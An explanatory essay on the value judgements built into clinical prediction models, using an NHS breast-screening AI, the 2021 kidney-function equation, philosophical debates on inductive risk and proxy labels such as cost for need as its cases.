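# Value judgements in medical AI: whose judgement a clinical model reflects, with cancer care as the test case

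## What a clinical model is and where people make choices in it

A clinical model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as a blood test or an X-ray, and returns an estimate or a recommendation. The simplest fit on a pocket card. The newest are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which developers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers to fit past cases. Doctors use both kinds to look for disease, predict its course and choose treatments. Breast cancer care is a leading area for AI models, as Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2020) noted in *The ethical, legal and social implications of using artificial intelligence systems*.

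Anyone who builds a clinical model makes value judgements, which are judgements about what is good, bad or more important. How likely a shadow on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is to be cancer is a factual question, but deciding how many healthy women a screening service should alarm to find one more cancer requires a value judgement, which more data will not settle. Somebody has to make that choice, on purpose or by default, before a screening model can be used.

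### From mammogram to recall

Version 1.2 of Google's mammography system is a convenient case to follow because two studies from March 2026 describe it at length. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it in the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when it replaces one of the two people who read each mammogram. An earlier version made fewer errors than human experts in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020).

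The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers examine each set of images. If they disagree (or, at some centres, if either sees something suspicious), an arbitration panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests or wait until the next screening round.

The developers trained the system on mammograms from 76,142 women, about five in six of them British and the rest American. Kelly and colleagues describe the collection as deliberately broad, and the developers checked it against national screening statistics. But according to Warren and colleagues, Hologic machines produced 88.7% of the examinations and Siemens machines 0.9%, though Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. Among 35 women with cancer whose images came from Siemens machines, the share of cancers found was 5.7 percentage points lower when a human reader was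 paired with the AI than when two humans read the images. With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance. The developers could have gathered more Siemens images first, or told centres with Siemens machines to wait. They also decided whose images the system would not read, such as those of women with breast implants. These exclusions covered 8.7% of the women in the study, who would still need two human readers.

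Developers then choose the training target, the quantity or event the model is built to predict. Google's system predicts breast cancer. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* instead describes a model that identifies mammograms that are not suspicious, with the aim of sparing healthy women a recall. A designer has to give a tool some goal, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) points out that this goal is always something the designer thinks worth achieving.

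What counts as "cancer" is also not clear-cut. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast, and only some cases would become invasive cancer. Screening studies usually count even a small, low-grade patch of DCIS, found by biopsy in a woman with no symptoms, as a detected cancer. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 135 of the 723 cancers, nearly a fifth, were in situ.

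A label is the answer attached to a training case, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for one woman's images, and the model learns from it. Developers can take labels from radiologists' gradings of how suspicious an image looks, or from pathology, meaning what a laboratory found in the tissue. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* notes that gradings are easy to collect in bulk because nobody needs a biopsy, but that they are more subjective, and a model that learns from them may flag whatever tends to worry radiologists. Labelling from pathology also requires rules. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, researchers matched each mammogram to any biopsy within the next 120 days and labelled the unmatched ones negative. Under that rule, a mammogram would be labelled "no cancer" if a biopsy first confirmed the cancer six months later.

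Many people would want a label for overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, but no such label exists. For example, a woman of 69 might have surgery for a slow-growing tumour found on a mammogram, when she would otherwise have died of heart disease at 80 without ever noticing it. Carter and colleagues explain that population studies can estimate how common such cases are, but clinicians generally cannot tell which women have been overdiagnosed. A model trained on biopsy results therefore learns to find overdiagnosed cancers along with the dangerous ones.

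During fitting, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, but people design the model's structure. In Google's system, one component assesses the four images together, another draws boxes around suspicious areas, and a third combines their results to score each box. The woman's overall score is the highest score of any box, which is a cautious design because a single suspicious spot is enough to give her a high score. The designers also chose to show readers the boxes that score above a cut-off, but not the scores. Warren and colleagues suggest that displaying a confidence value for each box might help.

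To test a model, researchers count its mistakes. A false positive is an alarm for someone without the disease, and a false negative is a miss in someone who has it. The Dutch screening records in *The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer* give a worked example. Of 63,895 women screened between 2003 and 2014, the programme recalled 3,792. Cancer turned up in 979 of them, and the other 2,813 were false positives. A further 413 women had an interval cancer, one diagnosed between a negative screening test and the next scheduled one, as when a woman gets the all-clear in March and finds a lump the following winter. Counting those 413 as false negatives gives:

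- Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags: 979 / (979 + 413), or about 70%.
- Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag: 59,690 / (59,690 + 2,813), or about 95.5%.

Both figures depend on the reference standard, the test or verdict that researchers treat as the truth when they score a model. Kelly and colleagues counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which covers the next three-yearly screening round and allows for late appointments. Of the 115,973 women in their main analysis, 2,001 had cancer by this definition. Of these, 876 had cancers found at the original screening, 336 had interval cancers, and 789 had cancers found at the next round. Against that standard, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers counted only the 876, the system's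 sensitivity was 91.3%. Counting only those cancers raises everyone's sensitivity because it excludes the ones that the original readers missed.

The researchers used long follow-up to be sure that healthy women really were healthy, so they replaced most women who had no later mammogram with women who did. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women who could not attend regularly.

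The last thing to set is the threshold, the score at which a model's output triggers an action. If scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold were 0.80, the model would flag a woman scoring 0.81 for recall but not a woman scoring 0.79. Kelly and colleagues set a separate threshold for each screening service, aiming for the highest sensitivity that clinical and operational limits allowed. The research team agreed the rules among themselves. Warren and colleagues say that other rules were possible, such as ones that sent fewer cases to arbitration, and that in real use each centre's staff would agree the setting. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* studies another commercial product, which comes with six preset thresholds, some favouring sensitivity and some specificity. Each threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one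 missed cancer, and simple arithmetic can give that number.

A trial run in London showed how much this setting affects recall rates. From November 2023 to February 2024, the system read mammograms at 12 sites without influencing anyone's care. With thresholds based on images from about 2016, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team made the thresholds stricter, aiming to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both, so the second service still missed the target by about three points. The team used recall rates to adjust the thresholds because they did not yet know which women had cancer, so they could quickly correct the number of recalls but had to wait to address missed cancers.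 Kelly and colleagues leave open whether it is better to recall more women and find more cancers or to recall fewer.

Even then, human arbitrators could overrule the score. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. The human reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but the arbitrators rejected many of these correct warnings, and only 8.8% were still marked for recall afterwards. They also overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a woman without cancer for recall. The decision that reaches the patient therefore combines the developers' judgement with the arbitrators'.

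### The same choices in a kidney equation

None of this began with AI. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, make the point with the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a standard index of how well the kidneys filter blood. Measuring the rate directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Doctors use the result to diagnose kidney disease, adjust drug doses and decide who is eligible for a transplant. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the 2021 version of the equation:

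eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 gets an eGFR of about 69, and at 1.4 he gets about 58. Every step of the calculation is visible, so anyone can check it.

One remaining choice is whose blood to study. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* reports that the equation's 2009 predecessor was based on 8,254 people in 10 studies. Yu and colleagues note that most participants in the original cohorts were Black or White, so nobody knew how well the result applied to many other groups. People with cancer were also mostly absent, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*. This is a problem because doctors use the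 number to guide drug doses.

The developers also chose a goal, which was to match an older equation when kidney function was poor and beat it when function was better. A common test of accuracy is the share of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. This margin is generous, since any estimate from 42 to 78 would count as a success for a patient with a true rate of 60. Yu and colleagues treat both the decision to aim for accuracy and the decision about how much is enough as value judgements. A team whose main worry was late referral for transplant might well have chosen a different goal.

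The third choice led to a public dispute. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, because in earlier studies Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same measured kidney function. The adjustment made the equation more accurate on average, but it also raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, which made their kidneys look healthier and could make a transplant seem less urgent. In 2020, major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, citing delays in transplant eligibility and objecting that it treated race as a biological category.

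Two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force that summer. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six things the task force weighed over ten months, including agreement with measured kidney function, patient-centredness and consequences for care. The task force recommended an equation that Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, had refitted without race.

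The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the new equation tends to put kidney function slightly too low in Black patients and slightly too high in everyone else, and that the old equation was more accurate for non-Black patients. The switch also changes who counts as ill. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* applied the new equation to 246.6 million people in the United States and found that it lowers the number with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. Inker and colleagues improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between Black and non-Black participants by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, but that test is more expensive and less widely available. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation and stopped reporting separate values for Black patients. It is hard to call any of these options neutral.

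### Evaluation and deliberation before rollout

Companies were already marketing AI for breast cancer detection when Carter and colleagues published their paper online in October 2019. They argue that every algorithm encodes values, usually without stating them, and dispute the common claim that AI is neutral. A screening algorithm may be designed to put avoiding missed cancers ahead of avoiding false alarms, or may work better for some groups of women than for others. Screening programmes involved the same kinds of value judgements before AI, when people set the cut-offs for recall. AI adds new ways for values to enter, including through the training data and the biases of the people who write the code.

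Carter and colleagues also argue that these values can be hard to discern, largely because deep learning, the technique behind most image-reading systems, is opaque. The Google example suggests a simpler obstacle, which is that developers may not write down their choices. They could report what counted as cancer and who agreed the threshold rules without anyone looking inside the network. Opacity matters more for questions such as why a system does worse on one make of scanner. Carter and colleagues' suggestion that health services should arguably prohibit AI that nobody can explain seems too strong. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that doctors prescribed aspirin long before they knew how it worked, and that evidence of benefit justified its use. Carter and colleagues also want suppliers to show which values and goals they built in, and suppliers could do that without explaining the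 network.

Carter and colleagues also want proof in research settings, data on patients' outcomes as well as accuracy, and detailed public discussion of what kind of AI is acceptable, all before health systems come to depend on the technology and find it difficult to reverse. For half a century, they write, health systems tended to adopt new tests because the tests performed well, without evidence that patients ended up better off, and screening programmes were slow to recognise overdiagnosis as a result. AI seemed to be going the same way. In most of the studies available in 2019, more than a quarter of the mammograms in the data showed cancer, whereas screening finds it in 0.5% to 0.8% of the women who attend. Carter and colleagues accept that their approach will slow adoption. If a system really does catch dangerous cancers sooner, delay also does harm, and that harm should be weighed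 too. The London run still supports their case for testing first, because a service that had gone live on the old thresholds would have discovered the large number of extra recalls with real patients.

They say there was little earlier scholarship on the ethics of AI in breast cancer care, and they drew mostly on general writing about AI. They added to this work by tying the general claim about values to the specific harms of screening, especially overdiagnosis, and by turning that claim into conditions a health system could impose before rollout.

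This raises two questions. The first is which judgements a given model reflects, and people can find that out, with some effort, from its data, labels and thresholds. The second is whose judgements it should reflect.

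## Can a clinical model be free of value judgements?

When Carter and colleagues claim that every algorithm encodes values, they repeat for software what some philosophers said about science seventy years ago. Those philosophers argued against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and social values should play no part in how scientists reason from evidence to conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can meet this ideal. His argument rests on inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, considered together with the harm the mistake would do. According to Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965.

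### Rudner's argument

Everyone agreed that values influence which problems scientists study, and that scientists have feelings like anyone else. Rudner thought these points too weak. An opponent could answer that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps feelings out of the laboratory. He wanted to find a value judgement inside the scientific work itself, and he argued as follows:

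1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. Accepting or rejecting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement.

Rudner pointed out that people want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but need much less evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a defective buckle would not kill anyone.

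The argument applies easily to a model that outputs "recall" or "do not recall". In the Dutch screening records, about three in four recalled women turned out not to have cancer. No surgeon would remove a breast on evidence that weak, but it is enough for a recall because an extra scan or a needle biopsy seems a small harm compared with a missed tumour, and that is a moral judgement. A programmer who keeps a default cut-off of 50% has in effect decided that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

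Rudner thought scientists might often make these judgements unconsciously, and he saw that as a danger because it leaves part of the scientific method out of control.

### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey disputed the first premise. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child. The scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" whether the child or the monkey will get the injection. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would give the veterinarian the wrong answer. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject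 it, and let each user weigh the consequences.

Jeffrey agreed that values matter to decisions. He objected that a scientist who issues one verdict for all purposes will serve some people badly, because people have different things at stake.

The modern equivalent is a model that reports a calibrated risk without a verdict. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so three in a hundred of the women who score 3% have cancer. People making different decisions can all use such scores, though no single verdict would suit them all. A screening service could recall a woman at 3%, while a surgeon would want far stronger evidence before operating. A seriously ill woman might prefer to have no more tests. A manager could add up thousands of scores to estimate how many biopsy appointments the clinic will need.

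Rudner and Jeffrey need not disagree about a model that outputs "recall", because recall is explicitly an action and both thought that choosing an action requires values. They disagree about whether producing a score also requires them.

Jeffrey was also more cautious about his conclusion than the usual reading of him suggests, as Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025). Jeffrey wrote that he seemed to have been driven to the conclusion, and he listed "great difficulties" with it. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, which he did not think anyone had supplied. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

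### Two answers to Jeffrey

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 3%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered this one of the weightiest objections to his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

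A person can be 3% confident of something without accepting any further claim about that confidence, so as pure philosophy the dispute looks like a stand-off. But before developers of medical software show a number to a doctor, they have to decide that it is good enough. Suppose that 1,000 women in a test get a score of 3% and that 30 of them have cancer, which matches the score exactly. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still easily be anywhere from about 2% to a little over 4%. That range is probably narrow enough for planning clinic appointments, but it may be too wide for a woman deciding whether to have a biopsy. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) similarly argues that the greater the inductive risk, the more stringently researchers need to validate a model whose workings they cannot see. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor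 makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

Douglas seems to give the stronger answer in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that values enter when scientists choose a method, sort what they see into categories and interpret the data. Rudner looked only at a much later stage, the end of an investigation, when a scientist accepts a result. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which researchers gave rats different doses for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

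With slides that hard to read, every label risks missing a tumour or reporting one that isn't there. Too many missed tumours make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false ones lead to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Anyone deciding which mistake to try harder to avoid on a borderline slide is making a judgement about health and livelihoods.

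This matters for Jeffrey's reply because the judgement is already in the data before anyone calculates a probability. If pathologists tend to call borderline breast biopsies "cancer" to avoid missing a case, a model trained on their labels will give such biopsies higher scores. Those scores can match the labels perfectly and still reflect the pathologists' caution.

Douglas thinks researchers often cannot avoid value judgements by estimating how uncertain each label is and carrying that uncertainty through to the result. For example, studies of disease in large populations often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well. Even where an estimate exists, somebody has to judge whether it is reliable enough. Scientists also cannot easily hand these judgements to an ethics overseer, because the overseer would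 need to follow the work at every stage, and the researchers are often the only people who can see where a mistake might arise.

Douglas qualifies the claim. Values matter little where there is hardly any uncertainty, or where nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake. They must never replace evidence. For example, a company's hope that its product works doesn't justify counting a missed cancer as a detected one. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) follows Douglas in giving values an "indirect role", in which they determine how much evidence a claim needs but don't change the evidence itself.

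Some philosophers think that the value judgements in a model sometimes make little difference. Eric Winsberg has argued that social values affect the probabilities that climate models produce, and Karaca reports two objections. Wendy Parker thinks that Winsberg exaggerates the influence, and Margaret Morrison accepts that estimating uncertainty has subjective elements but denies that this makes it any less a matter of knowledge.

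### A perfectly calibrated score with no threshold

The hardest case for Rudner's side is a model with perfectly calibrated scores and no threshold. Even such a model involves some choices, though some are much more important than others.

One choice is which event the score refers to, including how far ahead it looks. For the women in Kelly and colleagues' main analysis, a perfectly calibrated score would average 0.76% if it covered only the cancers found at the original screening, 1.05% with the interval cancers added, and 1.73% with those found at the next round as well. All three figures are correct, but a woman told only "your risk" could get a number more than twice as high under one definition as under another. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues note in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* that experts may not agree on how to define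 outcomes such as long-term benefit.

Giving every woman in that analysis a score of 1.73% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so calibration alone does not determine how finely a model should separate people. Calibration can also hide errors. If one group of women has a 1% risk and another group of the same size has a 3% risk, a score of 2% for everybody is right on average but wrong for each group, so somebody has to decide which groups to check.

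Populations also change. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* emphasises that machine learning relies on the assumption that the future will be like the past. The outdated thresholds in the London trial run show how risky that assumption can be.

Karaca argues that social values enter cancer classifiers mainly through the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training, because developers treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm. Weighting these errors differently produces different models from the same data. Karaca's argument seems right for a model that outputs a verdict.

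For a model that reports risks, developers can leave the costs out, and they should, because the costs distort the score. Suppose that the true risk is p and that a standard loss function (the logarithmic one) counts each missed cancer w times as heavily as a false alarm. The best-fitting score is then

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 10, a woman whose true risk is 2% gets a score of about 17%. Anyone who knows w can recover the true risk from the score, but a doctor who reads the 17% as her actual risk will greatly overestimate it.

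Developers still have to choose among loss functions that do not weight the errors. Sterkenburg describes a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits whose designers used the squared error because their training method needed a smooth loss function. Pursuing truth did not require that choice. But with plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the common unweighted loss functions lead to much the same predicted risks, so the choice will rarely matter to a patient.

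A reasonable test of whether a modelling choice involves a value judgement is whether a different choice would change anyone's care. Changing the predicted event, the time horizon or the population often would, but swapping one unweighted loss function for another usually would not.

A model that reports only risks leaves the value judgement of setting a threshold to its users. If a screening service buys such a model, its managers must pick a cut-off, or each reader will use their own and two women with the same score may get different treatment. Jeffrey would say that this rightly gives the decision to the people who know what is at stake. That is an advantage of reporting risks, but it does not make the model value-free.

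### Bias, error and preference

People often call a model "biased" when they object to its values, which confuses problems that need different remedies. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between a model's estimates and the truth. If only 2% of women with a risk score of 4% have cancer, the scores are biased in this sense, and developers can correct them without discussing how bad a false alarm is. An error is a slip that nobody defends once it is noticed, such as a clerk attaching one woman's biopsy result to another woman's mammogram.

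A personal preference concerns one's own life. A woman who hates needles may choose to wait and see, and she doesn't have to explain her choice to anyone. A value judgement also applies to other people. Someone who thinks a screening service should accept 20 false alarms to find one more cancer is proposing a rule for them and needs to give them reasons.

The 2021 kidney equation has a statistical bias, and researchers can measure how far its estimates are off for each group. Deciding whether to accept those errors in order to remove race from the formula required a value judgement.

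The motive for a choice is separate from its justification. Sterkenburg borrows an example from the philosopher Zina Ward, in which a politician votes for better care for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company. The policy may still have a good justification. Similarly, a manufacturer might choose a highly sensitive setting because it also sells follow-up scanners, and the setting could still be right for patients.

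### Accuracy, simplicity and moral values

*Making Intelligence* (2022) explains that, in the modern version of the value-free ideal, scientists may rely on epistemic values, which help people find the truth, when the data alone do not settle which theory to prefer. Thomas Kuhn's influential list of these values includes accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Under this ideal, moral, social and political values must stay out of the scientific reasoning itself, but Douglas notes that nearly everyone accepts moral limits on which projects scientists choose, how they treat human subjects and what people do with the results.

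Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line sharply. Sterkenburg discusses the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a sleeping drug. The trials did not account for differences in how men's and women's bodies process the drug, so women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, and simplicity is on Kuhn's list, but in this case the simplicity rested on a social assumption about whose body counts as normal.

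Even an epistemic value that seems neutral needs interpreting. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that data scientists have to specify such a value as well as choose it, and gives representative data as an example. A collection of mammograms might match the ages of a country's women but not the scanners its hospitals use.

Sterkenburg thinks Johnson's argument moves too quickly. The designers of the digit reader built in the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others. They had good reason to think this was true of handwriting, and a similar assumption seems sensible for specks of calcium in a breast. Sterkenburg still expects other considerations, such as convenience and the amount of computation required, to come in whenever someone turns a sound idea into a working program, so he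 does not conclude that algorithms are value-free.

The line between technical choices and value judgements is blurred, but it still seems usable. For any design choice, one can ask whether a person who cared only about getting the right answer would have a reason to make it. Such a person would often have a reason to choose a particular network structure, but no amount of data would give them a reason to count one missed cancer as equal to ten false alarms.

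### How much neutrality is left

Karaca also defends a limited form of neutrality. Deciding how heavily to weigh each kind of error requires social values, and so does choosing fair test data. But once people have chosen the test data and the performance measure, comparing the model's outputs with the correct answers is purely a matter of knowledge. Karaca takes this as a sign that social values are less pervasive than Douglas suggests.

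That seems correct, within limits. Anyone who repeats the count using Kelly and colleagues' definition of cancer and their thresholds will find that the system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, whatever they think about false alarms. But the dioxin slides show that the count is neutral only relative to the labels, which may already contain somebody's judgement about borderline cases.

Researchers make value judgements again when they draw a conclusion from the count. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction contest in which models did poorly at forecasting how people's lives would turn out. If researchers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments might miss the chance to target help better. If they wrongly concluded the opposite, governments might waste money on algorithms that harm the people they should help. As Rudner said, the strength of evidence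 needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. The same applies when researchers conclude from "the system flagged 54.1% of cancers" that "the system can replace a human reader".

Limited neutrality is still useful. A patient advocate who wants more recalls and a health economist who wants fewer can check the same count and agree on it, then argue about the cut-off. Karaca adds that outsiders can investigate why developers chose a particular loss function or training set, even when the network is opaque.

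## What the model is trained to predict

Developers can only train a model on what somebody has recorded, and hospital databases don't record some of the things that doctors and patients care about most, such as overdiagnosis and how much help a patient needs. They do record bills, biopsy results and dates of death, so developers choose one of these as a stand-in, or proxy. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for what decision-makers want to know and Y for the recorded proxy. In one of their examples, Y* is medical need and Y is the cost of medical care. Several proxies are usually available and they favour different patients, so choosing one is partly a value judgement.

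### The goal, the intended label and the recorded label

In the mid-1990s, a team that included Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained models on records of which pneumonia patients had died, to help doctors decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Tal (2023) recounts the case in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. A neural network predicted deaths well, but a simpler program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The rule arose because doctors knew that asthmatics were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that followed this rule would have given asthmatics low priority for admission.

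Tal uses the case to separate three things that are easy to confuse:

- The goal, which Tal calls the target variable, was each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care.
- The intended label was whether the patient actually died.
- The recorded label was what the hospital's files showed.

If a clerk marks a survivor as dead, the recorded label differs from the intended one, and careful checking can correct the error. The asthma problem would have remained even with perfect records, because the intended label itself differed from the goal. Tal calls this gap "target specification bias".

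More data from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, since doctors there would have kept treating asthmatics the same way. Finding it required someone who knew how the hospital worked. Switching to a better proxy doesn't always help either. Developers who use cost as a proxy for health can switch to a measure of illness, but the pneumonia model was already trained to predict death.

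Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy against its goal, with a margin of uncertainty, an idea borrowed from the science of measurement. The definition of the second assumes a caesium atom that nothing disturbs. No laboratory can provide one, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. By that standard, moving asthmatics up the queue makes the pneumonia model more accurate as well as fairer, even though its predictions then match the recorded deaths less closely. This seems right, but the advice will be harder to follow in medicine than in physics, because physicists have a good theory of what disturbs a caesium atom, whereas a hospital rarely knows how much intensive care improved a particular patient's chances. Tal also notes that patients, doctors, insurers and managers may disagree about what the goal is.

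### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Many choose these patients using commercial software that gives everyone a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one product that affects millions of people. Outsiders can seldom examine such software, but this team could compare patients' scores with their medical histories. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that 6,079 of the patients identified as Black and 43,539 as white. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically put forward patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and flagged those from the 55th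 to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctors said.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. In the very high-risk group, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The software predicted patients' future costs without using race, and by some measures of accuracy cost looked like a good proxy for health. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. A model that predicted cost correctly would therefore rank Black patients too low for how sick they were.

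NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains how the researchers measured the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, so 46.5% indicates the size of the problem, not what a retrained model would achieve.

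The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Black patients in that group had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost. The trade publication HealthExec reports that this reduced the excess by 84%, which would leave a little under 8,000 conditions.

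Cost was an understandable choice because bills are complete, cheap to collect and in a standard format. A spending forecast would have suited an insurer that only wanted to know next year's spending, but health systems used it to decide who needed help. The new target also depends on judgements about how much weight to give health against cost and which illnesses to count. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, warn that a general definition of complications in childbirth might overlook conditions that affect Black mothers in particular, such as fibroids. A count of chronic illnesses also misses those that have not been diagnosed, such as diabetes in a man who has not seen a doctor for ten years.

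### Five targets for a breast cancer model

Most women who go for screening want to avoid dying of breast cancer, and they would also like to avoid treatment they don't need. No database records whether screening achieved both for a particular woman. Developers could train a model on any of these events instead:

| Training target | What the model would learn to favour | Wait for the data | Who gains and who loses |
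|---|---|---|---|
| Any cancer detected | Whatever biopsies confirm, including DCIS and slow-growing tumours | Weeks or months | Women with dangerous early tumours gain; overdiagnosed women lose |
| Invasive cancer | Tumours that have broken out of the ducts, whether fast or slow | Months | Women with harmless DCIS gain; women whose DCIS would have turned invasive lose |
| Interval cancer | Fast-growing tumours and those hidden by dense tissue | One to three years, depending on the screening schedule | Women whom routine screening fails gain; women with slower but still dangerous tumours may lose |
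| Advanced cancer | Aggressive tumours, and signs that a woman will reach a doctor late | Several years | Women at risk of a late diagnosis gain; women whose tumours are dangerous but usually caught in time may lose |
| Death from cancer | Tumours that past treatment failed to cure | Ten years or more | Women with harmless tumours gain; women with dangerous but curable ones may lose |

Badal, Lee and Esserman (2023), in *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, recall that they used to count the number of stage 0 (in situ) tumours found as a measure of success in screening. They then realised that finding more of these tumours had not brought a matching fall in invasive cancers. They now also look at how many interval cancers, late-stage cancers and deaths a programme prevents. A developer who trains a model to predict "any cancer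 detected" risks returning to the old measure unintentionally.

Developers have a practical reason to do so, because the more meaningful events are rarer and take longer to appear. At the rate in Kelly and colleagues' main analysis, a developer who wanted data on 10,000 interval cancers would need records from about 3.5 million women and a wait of up to three years after each mammogram. Deaths take so long to accumulate that hospitals may have replaced their scanners and changed their drugs by the time the data are ready.

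Which cancers count as interval cancers also depends on the screening schedule. A tumour that causes a lump 20 months after a clear mammogram is an interval cancer under Britain's three-yearly screening. With yearly screening, a radiologist might have found it at a routine visit. The predictions of a model trained on one country's interval cancers therefore reflect that country's schedule as well as the tumours themselves.

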